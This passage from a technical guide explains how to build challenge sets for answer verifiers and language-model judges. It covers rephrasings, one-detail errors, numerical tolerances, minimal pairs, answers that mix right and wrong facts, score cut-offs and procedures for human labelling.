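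Their checkers saw each rewrite and said whether they agreed with it, which may have encouraged approval. A stricter method is to hide the intended label and mix the rephrasings with wrong answers, so that a checker who approves everything is easy to spot.

Swapping the two answers is another useful check, because a pure rephrasing should meet Bulian and colleagues' asymmetric definition in both directions. If the pair meets it in only one direction, the writer has added or lost information, and the pair tests the rule on extra detail instead of rephrasing.

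Checking a rephrased formula requires a calculation. When p is 2, (1 − p²)/3 and (−p² + 1)/3 both equal −1, while the incorrect (p² − 1)/3 equals 1. All three equal zero when p is 1, so the checker should try several values or use an algebra program. Converting the candidate answer back to the original unit catches most unit errors.

Language models can write the first drafts of the rephrasings. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes a tool that paraphrases, reformats, lengthens or shortens a response to test whether a judge's score changes. The tool validates the new versions before using them. For a set of a few hundred pairs, a person has time to check every draft.

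Real model outputs are the best source of rephrasings that nobody thought to write. While developing *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of the knowledge behind early reading, the researchers noticed that many models kept giving the same valid synonym for an expected answer, which was missing from the answer list. Models also share many mistakes, so a person should confirm that a synonym is valid before adding it to the set as a correct answer.

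## Wrong answers that differ in one detail

A subtle error is a wrong candidate that differs from a correct one in one detail, such as a digit, a unit or a name. Subtle errors are likely to produce false acceptances because many verifiers rely partly on how similar the two answers are.

If the reference answer is "$374,355.00", changing two characters gives the wrong answer "$374,535.00", but getting to the correct answer "374,355 dollars" takes nine changes. A verifier that accepts any candidate within a fixed number of character changes can't accept the correct answer without also accepting the wrong one. Counting shared words also fails when the error is in word order, since "Google bought YouTube" and "YouTube bought Google" contain the same words.

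Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, tested systems that judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. They took sentences from a standard dataset and replaced a single word or short phrase in each, such as "saxophone" with "electric guitar". Three systems that scored 85% to 88% on the standard test scored 52% to 66% on the 8,193 new pairs, where the researchers estimated human accuracy at 94%. The weakest system was right on 97.5% of the synonyms but only 2.1% of the changed ordinals, such as "fifth" and "16th". Its accuracy on contradictions also fell from 46% to 20% as the two words became more similar in meaning. The systems are now obsolete, but a verifier that does very well on rephrasings may still miss a changed detail.

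Wrong answers chosen at random don't test whether a verifier compares details. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), a study of judges whose own knowledge conflicts with the reference, has examples of random and plausible replacements. A random one changes the number of University of California campuses from 10 to 126, and a plausible one changes Iceland's "volcanoes" to "glaciers". A verifier could reject even the plausible answer just because the word looks different. Replacing 10 with 11 would be a better test.

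### Ten kinds of edit

A builder can create subtly wrong answers by editing correct ones. The examples below are invented, and the last column gives a case where the same kind of edit might leave the answer correct.

| Edit | Reference | Candidate | The answer may still be correct if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transposed digits | 1,149 metres | 1,194 metres | the rule allows a 5% error |
| Off by one | 12 days | 13 days | the question doesn't say whether to count the first day |
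| Sign | −50 | 50 | the question asks only for the size of a change |
| Order of magnitude | 4.5 million | 45 million | the question asks for a very rough estimate |
| Unit | 80 km/h | 80 mph | the units agree at that value, as −40 °C and −40 °F do |
| Date | 04/03/1932 | 03/04/1932 | one answer puts the month first |
| Similar name | George H. W. Bush | George W. Bush | the question fits both men |
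| Negation | The test is reliable | The test isn't reliable | the edit creates a double negative |
| Quantifier | Most of the samples | All of the samples | the edit goes from "all" to "some", which is still true |
| Swapped roles | Google bought YouTube | YouTube bought Google | the relation works both ways, as marriage does |

Some subjects also need their own types of wrong answer. For example, Liu and colleagues' error patterns include interval endpoints, where "(2, 5)" is wrong if the reference is "[2, 5]".

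As with rephrasings, each candidate should contain only one edit. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in models' mathematics, keeps its categories separate by counting an error as a sign error only if the first wrong value has the right magnitude and the wrong sign. If the magnitude is wrong too, the error counts as an arithmetic error.

A person should also read every edited answer, because an edit can produce nonsense, as when "Syria" replaces "Jordan" in a sentence about Michael Jordan. A verifier might reject nonsense without comparing it with the reference, and the builder would wrongly conclude that it had detected the changed detail. Glockner and colleagues filtered out unusual word combinations, then had three crowdworkers check each remaining pair and discarded the pair if any of them found the new sentence incorrect or ungrammatical.

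### Choosing the size of a numerical error

When an edit changes a number, the new answer is wrong only if it falls outside the tolerance in the equivalence rule. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026), a benchmark of calculations used in radiotherapy and medical imaging, plants errors such as transposed digits or missing factors in a colleague's calculation. Each planted error must move the final result outside the tolerance, which is 0.5% or 1% depending on the calculation. The prompt given to the model being tested states the tolerance.

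The type of edit alone doesn't determine the size of the error. Swapping two neighbouring digits, a and b, changes a number by:

change = 9 × |a − b| × 10^k

Here 10^k is the place value of the right-hand digit. Swapping the last two digits of 1,149 changes it by 9 × 5 × 1 = 45, or 3.9%. In 374,355, swapping the second 3 with the 5 after it changes the number by 9 × 2 × 10 = 180, or 0.05%. Swapping the first two digits changes it by 360,000, or 96%. A verifier with a 1% tolerance would accept only the 0.05% error. If a builder wrote 20 "transposed digit" errors without calculating their sizes, this verifier could accept almost any proportion of them.

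It is better to choose several sizes deliberately, including some just inside and just outside the tolerance. Suppose the reference is 2,500 and the rule allows a 1% error, so that any number from 2,475 to 2,525 is correct:

| Candidate | Difference from 2,500 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 2,480 | −0.8% | correct |
| 2,520 | +0.8% | correct |
| 2,470 | −1.2% | wrong |
| 2,530 | +1.2% | wrong |
| 2,575 | +3% | wrong |
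| 2,750 | +10% | wrong |
| 25,000 | +900% | wrong |

The results show what tolerance the verifier applies in practice. If it accepts 2,575 but rejects 2,750, it behaves as if the tolerance were between 3% and 10%. If it rejects 2,520, it is too strict. A language model may have no sharp limit, so the builder should repeat the series with several references.

The same approach works for a rounding rule. If the reference is 3.14, an answer of 3.144 rounds to it, but 3.146 rounds to 3.15.

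Candidates exactly on the tolerance limit are best avoided, because the verdict can depend on how computers store decimals. With a reference of 3.14 and an absolute tolerance of 0.01, a program using standard double-precision arithmetic accepts 3.15 but rejects 3.13, although both differ from the reference by exactly 0.01.

Zero and negative reference answers need separate treatment. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) uses a relative tolerance of 5%, which would allow no error when the reference is zero, so its grader accepts anything between −0.05 and 0.05 in that case. The grader also accepts an alternative sign where conventions legitimately differ, so changing the sign doesn't make those answers wrong.

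Very large errors can be too easy to detect. Nusrat reports that a checker doing no calculation would catch 37% of the planted errors while wrongly flagging 5% of the correct results. A builder can check for this problem by running the verifier without the reference. If it still rejects most of the wrong candidates and accepts most of the correct ones, the errors are obvious without a comparison.

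### Off-by-one errors and the size of the reference

A count or a year that is off by one is wrong, but a relative tolerance accepts it once the reference is large enough. With a tolerance p and a reference r, a verifier accepts an error of 1 whenever 1 ≤ p × r, or r ≥ 1/p:

| Relative tolerance | Smallest reference for which an off-by-one answer passes |
|---|---|
| 5% | 20 |
| 1% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 |
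| 0.01% | 10,000 |

In the audit from *Where the Verifier Fails*, the checker with the off-by-one flaw is the one that compares text, then numbers, then algebra. Its tolerance is 0.0001, or 0.01%, so 10,001 passes when the reference is 10,000. Xin grouped the off-by-one results by the size of the reference:

| Reference | Off-by-one answers judged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| below 10 | 20 | 0% |
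| 10 to 99 | 134 | 0% |
| 100 to 999 | 560 | 0% |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 367 | 0% |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 131 | 100% |
| 100,000 and above | 75 | 100% |
| All | 1,287 | 16.0% |

The average of 16.0% is misleading because the checker accepted either all or none of the answers in each row. The average is the proportion of references that were 10,000 or larger (206 out of 1,287). Xin gives a 95% confidence interval of 14.1% to 18.1%, but this applies only to references with the same mix of sizes. The same checker would accept nearly every off-by-one answer on a set of house prices and none on a set of people's ages.

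A builder should therefore include reference answers in every size range and report a separate result for each range. A set with no reference answers above 9,999 would not have revealed this flaw. The other three checkers in the audit rejected every off-by-one answer at every size, so the flaw comes from this checker's tolerance, not from rule-based checking in general.

### Minimal pairs

A verifier that rejects most answers can reject a wrong one without detecting the error. Minimal pairs help rule this out. The builder writes two candidate answers that differ in only one detail, such as "The bridge is 1,149 metres long" and "The bridge is 1,194 metres long", and gives both to the verifier with the same question and reference answer. The verifier gets credit for the pair only if it accepts the correct candidate and rejects the wrong one.

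If the verifier can't detect the swapped digits, it will probably give both candidates the same verdict. It will then be right about one and wrong about the other, whether it tends to accept or reject.

Judge models can make opposite errors on units. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports a manual check of 100 verdicts on mathematical answers from each of three judge models. Gemma-2-27B had a false-acceptance rate of 15% and no false rejections, while GPT-4o had no false acceptances and a false-rejection rate of 10%. Every error involved units. A test containing only wrong answers would have missed GPT-4o's errors, and one containing only right answers would have missed Gemma's. A pair of answers, one with the correct unit and one with a wrong unit, would expose either problem. These models are older, and the samples are small.

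Without balanced pairs, a system can score well by always giving the same answer. In the 2018 single-word test, 7,164 of the 8,193 items are contradictions, so a system that always answered "contradiction" would have scored 87%, more than any system in the study. Glockner and colleagues acknowledge this bias and advise against using the set as a main test.

In *MOCHA*, Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2020) applied minimal pairs to grading answers about a text. They collected about 40,000 human scores, from 1 to 5, and used them to train a metric called LERC. Most of the scored answers came from models that were weak even then. The researchers worried that a metric could do well on those answers but fail on better answers from later models, so they wrote a separate set of 200 minimal pairs by hand. One pair, about a boss who promoted an employee, contrasts "Taylor appreciates Kendall" with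 "Kendall appreciates Taylor".

LERC gave the better candidate a higher score in 80% of the pairs. Two embedding-based metrics did so in about 66%. Three metrics that count shared words averaged between 53.5% and 58% across the four source datasets, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The 80% probably overstates how well LERC would work as a verifier, because it measures only how often LERC scored the correct answer higher than the wrong one. A metric that gives the correct answer 5.0 and the wrong one 4.9 gets full credit for the pair, but a verifier that accepted every score above 4 would accept both. Outside the minimal pairs, LERC gave "19" a score of 5 when the reference was the age 18, although people scored it 1. This is possibly because the researchers had removed every pair in which both answers were numbers from one of their source datasets, since unequal numbers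 there were always wrong. Removing them saved annotation work but left fewer examples from which LERC could learn to detect this error.

A builder can also add a rephrasing of the correct answer to each pair. *Judge Reliability Harness* tests judges with edits that change the right verdict and edits that preserve it. If the reference is "1,149 metres", a verifier that rejects both "1,194 metres" and "1.149 km" may be rejecting anything that looks different from the reference. A verifier that rejects only "1,194 metres" has probably compared the lengths.

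### How language-model judges handle small errors

Recent judges still accept many small numerical errors. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) began with 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. A program changed the final answer slightly, by shifting it by one or two, swapping two digits or changing a single digit. In another version, it made the same change everywhere the answer appeared in the working. Three language models judged each version three times, and the majority verdict counted.

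| Judge | Accepted: correct solution | Accepted: wrong final answer | Accepted: wrong answer throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 93% | 18% | 25% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 98% | 34% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 90% | 71% | 62% |

The three models accept correct solutions at similar rates, but they differ more in how often they judge both a correct solution and its edited version correctly. Each correct solution and its edited version form a minimal pair, and the two acceptance rates limit how often a judge could have got both right. If a judge accepts 93% of the correct solutions and rejects 82% of the wrong ones, it judges both correctly in at least 93 + 82 − 100 = 75% of the pairs, and in no more than 82%. The range is 64% to 66% for Qwen3.6 and only 19% to 29% for the distilled model.

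These judges assessed a whole solution instead of matching a short answer to a reference, so a verifier with a reference would probably have lower error rates. The distilled model is also much smaller than the other two.

In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) gave judges a text that contained the right information. They used a language model to change one claim in a set of source passages. For example, a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games became 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered a question from the altered passages, and the same three models then checked the answers against the originals. When an answer contained the false claim, the judges flagged an error in 84.6% of 1,212 verdicts. They had to find the correct claim in passages of text, which is harder than comparing two short answers.

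The changes covered names, numbers, dates, causes, negation and reversed relations. The researchers checked, among other things, that each new value was of the right type, that it would change the answer and that the original passages contradicted it. The main results exclude the 25 of the 300 altered records that failed at least one check.

A builder should also check the unedited details in both the correct and the wrong answer of each minimal pair. One reviewer read 25 answers that a judge had flagged even though they hadn't adopted the planted claim, and found that 22 contained a different error. Without that review, those 22 would have counted as false alarms.

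How easily a judge notices an edit may also depend on whether the edit involves symbols or words. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested judges on altered reasoning steps and found that mathematical objects such as fractions and roots were more common in the steps o4-mini caught, while procedural words such as "let" and "substitute" were more common in those it wrongly accepted. Its explanations for accepting them used phrases such as "directly follows". A verifier that catches changed digits may still miss negations or swapped roles.

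### Do edited errors resemble real ones?

The main objection to edited errors is that models may rarely make them. A verifier could then fail the challenge set because of errors that almost never appear in use, or pass it and still accept the errors that models do make.

Models do make errors of this kind. Even the four best models in Nusrat's benchmark, which scored at least 99.3% on the calculations, made three tenfold decimal errors. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) describes 13 GPT-3.5 answers that all five judge models gave full marks and the human marker gave zero. The errors were often a wrong order of magnitude or a missing unit conversion. The judges had no reference solution, so the test shows that such errors can look convincing but doesn't measure how often a verifier with a reference would accept them.

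But many real errors arise in other ways. In *MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025), people classified 610 wrong solutions from three models. Logical errors made up 52%, computational errors 38% and errors of expression 10%. A logical error can produce a final number that looks nothing like the reference, which makes it easier for a verifier to reject. Real errors can also be systematic. In Nusrat's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out the same correction factor in 19 of 20 calculations of one type, an error that changing digits at random wouldn't reproduce.

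Such errors can also be harder to catch than planted errors in general. Five of the 12 models that Nusrat tested detected at least 96.7% of planted errors, most of which were large, with few false alarms. The missing correction factor changed the result by 3% in one published example. In a smaller test on that error, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 6 of 20 wrong results, although it had applied the correction in all 20 of its own calculations. Twenty cases are too few for a precise rate. The models had no reference, so they had to recompute each result.

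The experiment by Taşaltı and colleagues gives more direct evidence that the way an error is planted affects how hard the test is. A model's wrong answer usually follows from its working, but an answer made wrong by changing only the final number contradicts the working. Two of the three judges accepted more wrong answers when the working agreed with them, so changing only the final number made the test too easy for these judges, though it made the test slightly harder for the third, the distilled model.

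Judges' accuracy also appears to depend on who made the errors. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared how four language models graded 224 exam solutions by high-school students and 224 model-written solutions to the same problems. Experts had marked both groups in the same way. All four judges were more accurate on the model-written solutions. Gemini 3 Pro's mean squared error relative to the experts' marks was 1.24 on those and 2.96 on the students' work. This evidence is indirect because neither group contained edited answers, but errors invented by a person may also be harder or easier to judge than errors made by a model.

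If a candidate answer includes working, a builder can make an edited error more realistic by changing the value everywhere it appears. A builder can also use Selvam and Ghosh's method, in which a model writes the answer from an altered source, so the planted error appears in the model's own wording. Natural subtle errors are harder to collect, but a builder can find them by selecting real outputs that people have labelled wrong and that are closest to the reference in value or wording.

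The builder should then report the results for edited and natural errors separately, because a combined rate would depend on how many of each the set contains. If a verifier accepts 40% of edited errors and 5% of natural ones, it has a weakness that the answering models seldom trigger. This verifier may be good enough to grade a benchmark, but if it will supply rewards for training, the builder should fix the weakness first, because training can make the errors it accepts more common.

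## Answers that mix right and wrong facts

A mixed-fact answer contains at least one right fact and at least one wrong one. These answers show whether a verifier checks every fact in an answer or accepts it as soon as one fact matches. They are hard to label because people can reasonably disagree about how much one wrong fact matters.

### Four forms and their labels

Suppose one question asks only for the length of the Sydney Harbour Bridge, with the reference answer "1,149 metres". Another asks for the length and the opening year, with the reference answer "1,149 metres, 1932".

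| Form | The question asks for | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong part | length and year | 1,149 metres, opened in 1923 |
| False addition | length | 1,149 metres, opened in 1923 |
| Contradiction | length | It is 1,149 metres long. Its length is 1,194 metres. |
| Missing part | length and year | 1,149 metres |

The wrong part and the false addition have identical wording, so a verifier that doesn't receive the question can tell them apart only from the reference. A wrong part gives a false answer to something the person asked, and almost any rule would reject it. A false addition answers the whole question but gets something else wrong. A contradiction gives both the right length and a wrong one, so the reader can't tell which is right. An answer with a missing part contains nothing false, so strictly it isn't a mixed-fact answer, and the builder should put it in a separate category.

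The sample rule above rejects all four, but other graders treat them differently. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes FactForm, a grader in which a language model fills in a short form and a program converts the entries to a score between 0 and 1. The model is given the reference answers and, where available, a factual note from Wikipedia. FactForm doesn't penalize errors in details the question doesn't ask about, so the false addition scores 1. The contradiction scores 0.25 because it gives two answers and no final choice. The missing part scores 0.6 if the note doesn't settle whether the answer is correct. If an answer makes a false statement about what was asked, the program multiplies its score by 0.25, so the wrong part scores at most 0.25. The final score also gives a 10% weight to the model's own estimate of how likely the answer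 is to be correct.

Simpler prompts also differ in how they treat mixed answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) has a prompt for questions with several right answers, and it accepts an incomplete list if every item is right. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) uses a prompt that accepts a wordy answer if it eventually gives the right information, but rejects an answer that contradicts the correct one. The contradictory answer about the bridge fits both of these rules, because it gives the right information and also contradicts it.

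### The boundary with subtle errors

If the question asks for length and year, "1,149 metres, opened in 1923" is a mixed-fact answer, but its swapped digits also make it a subtle error. The builder has to decide which category such pairs belong in, because the choice can change the results for each category.

Suppose a set has 70 pairs that fit only the subtle-error category, 40 that fit only the mixed-fact category and 10 that fit both. Suppose also that a verifier wrongly accepts only the 10 that fit both. If the builder counts those 10 as subtle errors, the false-acceptance rates are 12.5% for subtle errors and 0% for mixed-fact answers. If the builder counts them as mixed-fact answers, the rates are 0% and 20%.

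Counting facts is a simple way to separate mixed-fact answers from subtle errors. A wrong candidate is a mixed-fact answer if it states two or more facts and at least one is right, however large or small the mistake. If it states only one fact and the mistake is small, it is a subtle error.

This category only works if the builder defines what counts as one fact. A number and its unit should count as one fact, and so should a full date. Otherwise "19 April 1999" would be a mixed-fact answer when the reference is "20 April 1999", because the month and year are right. This example comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations of search and question-answering systems. *Evaluating the Evaluation* (Voorhees, 2003) reports that TREC assessors disagreed about whether slightly wrong dates and quantities were "wrong" or "inexact".

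Adding a candidate with a large error helps explain why a verifier accepts one with a small error. If it accepts "1,149 metres, opened in 1923" but rejects "1,149 metres, opened in 1750", it probably missed the swapped digits. If it accepts both, it probably isn't checking the year.

### Why verifiers accept these answers

A verifier that searches the candidate for the reference will accept the false addition and the contradiction, because both contain "1,149 metres". It will reject the wrong part, because "1932" is missing.

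This kind of search reduces false rejections but introduces some false acceptances. Feng and colleagues compared it with exact match on 141 answers that people had judged, 115 as right and 26 as wrong. Exact match rejected 48 of the right answers and accepted none of the wrong ones, while the search rejected 19 and accepted two. Two false acceptances are too few to show how often mixed facts cause such errors.

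Word overlap has a different weakness. If the reference is "1,149 metres, opened in 1932", the candidate with 1923 shares four of its five words and has an F1 of 80%. The correct answer "1.149 km, 1932" shares only one word and has an F1 of 25%. The problem grows with length. If the reference and the candidate each have w words and differ in only one, then:

F1 = 1 − 1/w

One wrong word in a 20-word answer therefore leaves an F1 of 95%.

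Language models can also give credit for correct material around a wrong answer. *Pass or Fail?* (2026), a study of Greek examination questions, describes a question that asked which word in an ancient text a pronoun referred to. The candidate answered incorrectly but explained the wider passage, and the judge model, Gemma-3-27B, gave partial credit for the explanation. This single example doesn't show how common the mistake is.

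### Building a mixed-fact answer

1. Check that the reference contains every part the question asks for. Feng and colleagues found a reference that gave only the end point of a river when the question asked for both its source and its end. With such a reference, a complete and correct answer looks as if it has an unsupported addition.
2. Split the reference into facts. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, a study of how to detect unsupported claims in generated text, told annotators to ask what must be true for the entire claim to be true. Their example is "As of 2021, India overtook China as the country with the largest population". It has three parts: India became the most populous country, this happened as of 2021, and China held that position before.
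3. Mark the facts that the question requires.
4. Change one fact or add a false one. Look up anything you add, because an invented detail may turn out to be true.
5. Complete the minimal pair with the true fact, as in "1,149 metres, opened in 1932".
6. Put the wrong fact at the beginning in some answers and at the end in others.
7. Record the form, the wrong fact, its position and whether the question requires it.

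The position of the wrong fact matters because some verifiers check only part of the answer. For example, the toy verifier that checks only the first number accepts "1,149 metres, opened in 1923" but rejects "Opened in 1923, it is 1,149 metres long". It would also reject "Opened in 1932, it is 1,149 metres long", where both facts are right, so the correct rejection doesn't show that it detected the error.

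### TREC's "inexact" label

TREC's question-answering evaluation once accepted any short text that contained the right answer. For one question in 2001, systems had to name the US river known as the Big Muddy. The responses that assessors accepted included a string of fragments that listed the Mississippi alongside Minnesota and the Gulf of Mexico.

The rules changed in 2002 for the evaluation organised by NIST, the US standards institute. According to NIST's *Overview* of that year's evaluation, answers now had to consist of "nothing more or less than an answer". Assessors labelled each response right, wrong, not supported or not exact. A response was "not exact" if it contained a correct answer supported by the document it cited, but also included other material or left out part of the answer. Only "right" responses counted towards the score.

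The inexact label doesn't separate true additions from false ones. "1,149 metres, opened in 1932" and "1,149 metres, opened in 1923" would both be inexact if the question asked only for the length. The label was also hard to apply consistently. Voorhees found that splits between "right" and "inexact" made up a third of all disagreements among the assessors. When the answer was Nicole Kidman, for instance, some accepted "Kidman" or "actress Nicole Kidman" and others called them inexact.

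### Strict, graded and fact-by-fact labels

A builder can label an answer that mixes right and wrong facts as right or wrong overall, give it a graded score, or label each fact separately. Checking facts separately is an established method for longer texts. Metropolitansky and Larson follow earlier work such as FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 to measure the factual precision of long generated texts.

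For a short answer, we can calculate two graded scores from the fact labels:

precision = right facts ÷ facts stated

recall = required facts that are right ÷ facts required

The table applies them to the question that asks for length and year. The strict labels follow the sample rule.

| Candidate | Strict label | Precision | Recall | Fact labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,149 metres, 1923 | wrong | 50% | 50% | length right, year wrong |
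| 1,149 metres | wrong | 100% | 50% | length right, year missing |
| 1,149 metres, 1932, built in two years | wrong | 67% | 100% | length and year right, addition wrong |
| 1,194 metres, 1923 | wrong | 0% | 0% | length and year wrong |

A strict label is the simplest to use, and it matches the accept-or-reject verdict of most verifiers. But it treats a half-right answer the same as a completely wrong one, which can slow learning when the verifier supplies rewards. If a model produces eight answers to a hard two-part question and none is fully right, they all receive 0. If training compares each reward with the group's average, the model learns nothing from that question.

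A graded reward would separate those answers, but it can also encourage bad ones. A score based only on recall gives "1,149 or 1,194 metres" full marks on the question about length, and a score based only on precision lets a model leave out uncertain facts without penalty.

Fact labels keep the most information. The builder can convert them to a strict label or a graded score, and can recalculate both if the equivalence rule changes. The main drawback is extra annotation, but 50 mixed-fact answers with three facts each need only 150 judgements.

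Merging labels can hide whether a claim was partly refuted or just lacked sufficient evidence. In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson gave annotators separate labels for claims with at least one refuted part and claims with insufficient evidence, then merged both into "Not Fully Supported". They left claims labelled "Inconclusive", meaning the evidence conflicted, out of the main comparison.

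Merging the labels makes sense for finding text that goes beyond its sources, but it doesn't suit an answer verifier. If the reference is only "1,149 metres", it provides no evidence for "opened in 1923" or "opened in 1932", so both answers would be labelled "Not Fully Supported". A challenge set should record whether an added fact is false or merely missing from the reference.

### How model graders treat partly right answers

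Graders that can give partial credit tend to give more of it to wrong answers. Feng and colleagues tested three versions of a language-model judge, all using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a list of reference answers. They compared the scores with human labels on 384 answers to factual questions:

| Judge's scale | Average score for wrong answers | Average marks lost on right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | 0.027 | 0.198 |
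| Any score from 0 to 1 | 0.062 | 0.169 |
| Five points, from 0 to 1 | 0.071 | 0.161 |

On average, the five-point judge gave wrong answers more than twice as much credit as the binary judge did, but deducted less from right ones. These averages cover all wrong answers, not just those that mix right and wrong facts. They also don't show how the judge distributed the credit. An average of 0.071 could mean that about 7% of wrong answers received full marks, or that about 28% received 0.25.

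Graders are also less consistent when they give partial verdicts. When Feng and colleagues ran four earlier graders twice on the same answers, verdicts such as "partial" were among the least likely to be repeated, while decisions between correct and incorrect changed far less often.

People and models often disagree about these cases too. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared human and GPT-4o judgements on whether a passage supported a sentence in a generated answer, and found that most disagreements involved partial support. Another person and another model reassessed the disputed cases, and both agreed more often with GPT-4o than with the original human judge. Some apparent verifier errors on mixed-fact answers may therefore be labelling errors.

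Model graders are sometimes stricter than people. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, a model judge wrongly rejected answers in 10.8% of all cases and wrongly accepted them in 0.9%. These errors affected 15% of the right answers and 3% of the wrong ones. One cause was that the judge rejected answers that were consistent with the facts but lacked detail, while people accepted them. A grader may therefore be strict about missing details but lenient about false additions, so a builder should report the four forms separately.

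### How the cut-off changes a verdict

A verifier that gives partial scores needs a cut-off before we can compare it with right-or-wrong labels such as those on the 273 pairs. *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* doesn't give one for its protocol, so we can't tell which partial scores counted as accepting an answer.

The problem mainly affects references that are full sentences. For these, the protocol gives 0.4 to 0.6 for partial overlap, 0.7 to 0.9 for high similarity with minor differences, and 0 if the candidate contradicts the reference. Suppose the reference is "The bridge is 1,149 metres long and opened in 1932" and the candidate gives the year as 1923. The candidate could count as a partial overlap because the length matches, as highly similar because only two digits are swapped, or as a contradiction because the years differ.

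The human label is "wrong". If the verifier accepts any score at or above the cut-off, its verdicts are:

| How the model describes the candidate | Score | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| contradiction | 0 | rejects | rejects |
| partial overlap | 0.4 | rejects | rejects |
| partial overlap | 0.6 | accepts (error) | rejects |
| minor difference | 0.8 | accepts (error) | accepts (error) |

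If the model gives a score of 0.6 to an answer that should be rejected, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 turns a false acceptance into a correct rejection, even though the score has not changed.

The cut-off matters less for numbers and short phrases. The protocol gives them 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and deducts 0.1 if the answer box is missing, so a right answer without a box scores 0.9, which passes at either cut-off. The deduction doesn't apply to sentences, so it can't lower a partial-overlap score.

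A higher cut-off can also reject right answers. In multiple-choice questions, the protocol gives exactly 0.7 to a response with the correct letter in the box followed by the text of that option. This response passes if the rule is "at least 0.7" and fails if it is "above 0.7".

If ten mixed-fact answers in the 273-pair set changed verdict, accuracy would move by 3.7 percentage points. The protocol made 35 fewer errors than the plain prompt, so a different cut-off could shrink its lead considerably but would have to change many verdicts to remove it. Using the score directly as a training reward would avoid the cut-off, but the answer that scored 0.6 would then get 60% of the full reward despite its wrong year.

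A cut-off that works on one dataset may not work on another. Metropolitansky and Larson tried cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.9 for AlignScore, a program that estimates whether a source supports a claim. The best was 0.6 on one dataset and 0.9 on the other. A builder should choose the cut-off on separate labelled pairs before running the test, publish it with the results, and report how many mixed-fact answers change verdict at slightly higher and lower cut-offs.

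## Labelling by people and measuring their agreement

Human labels determine which of a verifier's verdicts count as errors, so a wrong label can make a correct verdict look like a mistake. An annotator working alone may overlook a swapped digit or misapply the rule without anyone noticing. When two people label every pair independently, the builder can check the pairs on which they disagree.

### Pilot and training

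The builder first tests the draft rule in a pilot. Two people label 30 to 50 pairs that cover every category and won't appear in the finished set, then discuss each disagreement. Sometimes one of them has missed a detail, but if both can defend their labels from the wording of the rule, the rule has a gap. The builder then fixes the gap and runs another small pilot with new pairs.

Xuzhao Li and colleagues (2025) revised their guidelines throughout the work. Their benchmark, also called *VerifyBench* but separate from Yan and colleagues' set, has 3,989 model answers to advanced questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. When annotators met a disputed case, they consulted a standards team, agreed on a label and added the case to the guidelines. Revising the guidelines during labelling catches problems that a pilot misses, but labels made before a change may follow an older rule.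 A builder who changes a rule during the main round should relabel the pairs it affects.

After the pilot, the annotators study worked examples and take a test of about 20 pairs whose labels are already settled. The test needs plenty of wrong answers that look right, because someone who skims would pass a test made of exact matches. Anyone who fails can review their mistakes and retake the test with different pairs.

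Annotators can label most short factual answers with only care, a calculator and a reference work. Subject experts are necessary when annotators can't easily look up whether two answers match. Anyone can find out that NaCl is sodium chloride, but judging whether an unusual description of a biological mechanism is correct takes training. The cross-domain VerifyBench used specialists in each of its four subjects, and its guidelines accept technical, everyday and Latin terms in biology as long as they are accurate. A quick way to check whether a set needs experts is to have one label the pilot pairs too. If the other annotators' labels match the expert's, the builder can use the expert only for disputes.

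### Two independent labels

In the main round, each annotator sees only the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer. The builder hides the intended category because a name such as "subtle error" would reveal the label. Annotators also shouldn't see each other's labels or any verifier's verdict, since they may defer to those judgements. The items should appear in random order, with the two halves of a minimal pair far apart, because seeing them close together would point the annotator to the edited detail.

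Weng and Huang (2026), in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, took most of these precautions. They tested models that check statements about videos, using 400 videos with three statements each: a true description, the same description with one detail changed, and a denial that the event happened. Two people from outside the research team judged all 1,200 statements without seeing any model output or each other's labels. However, they saw the three statements about each video together, so after a few videos they could have guessed that exactly one was true, which may have raised their agreement.

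Annotators also need an option for pairs they can't decide, such as "undecidable" in the sample rule above. Weng and Huang's annotators chose "cannot determine" for 24 and 20 of the 1,200 statements. If they had been forced to guess, some of those labels would have been random.

Labelling every pair twice in a set the size of the 273-pair one takes 546 judgements. At two minutes each, that is about 18 hours, so there is little reason to label only a sample twice.

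### Settling disagreements

A third person should settle each disagreement, first labelling the pair without seeing the existing labels and then reading the reasons for them. This adjudicator shouldn't be one of the original annotators, who would be defending their own decisions. *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, used 13 annotators and gave the final decisions to two senior people from outside the annotation team.

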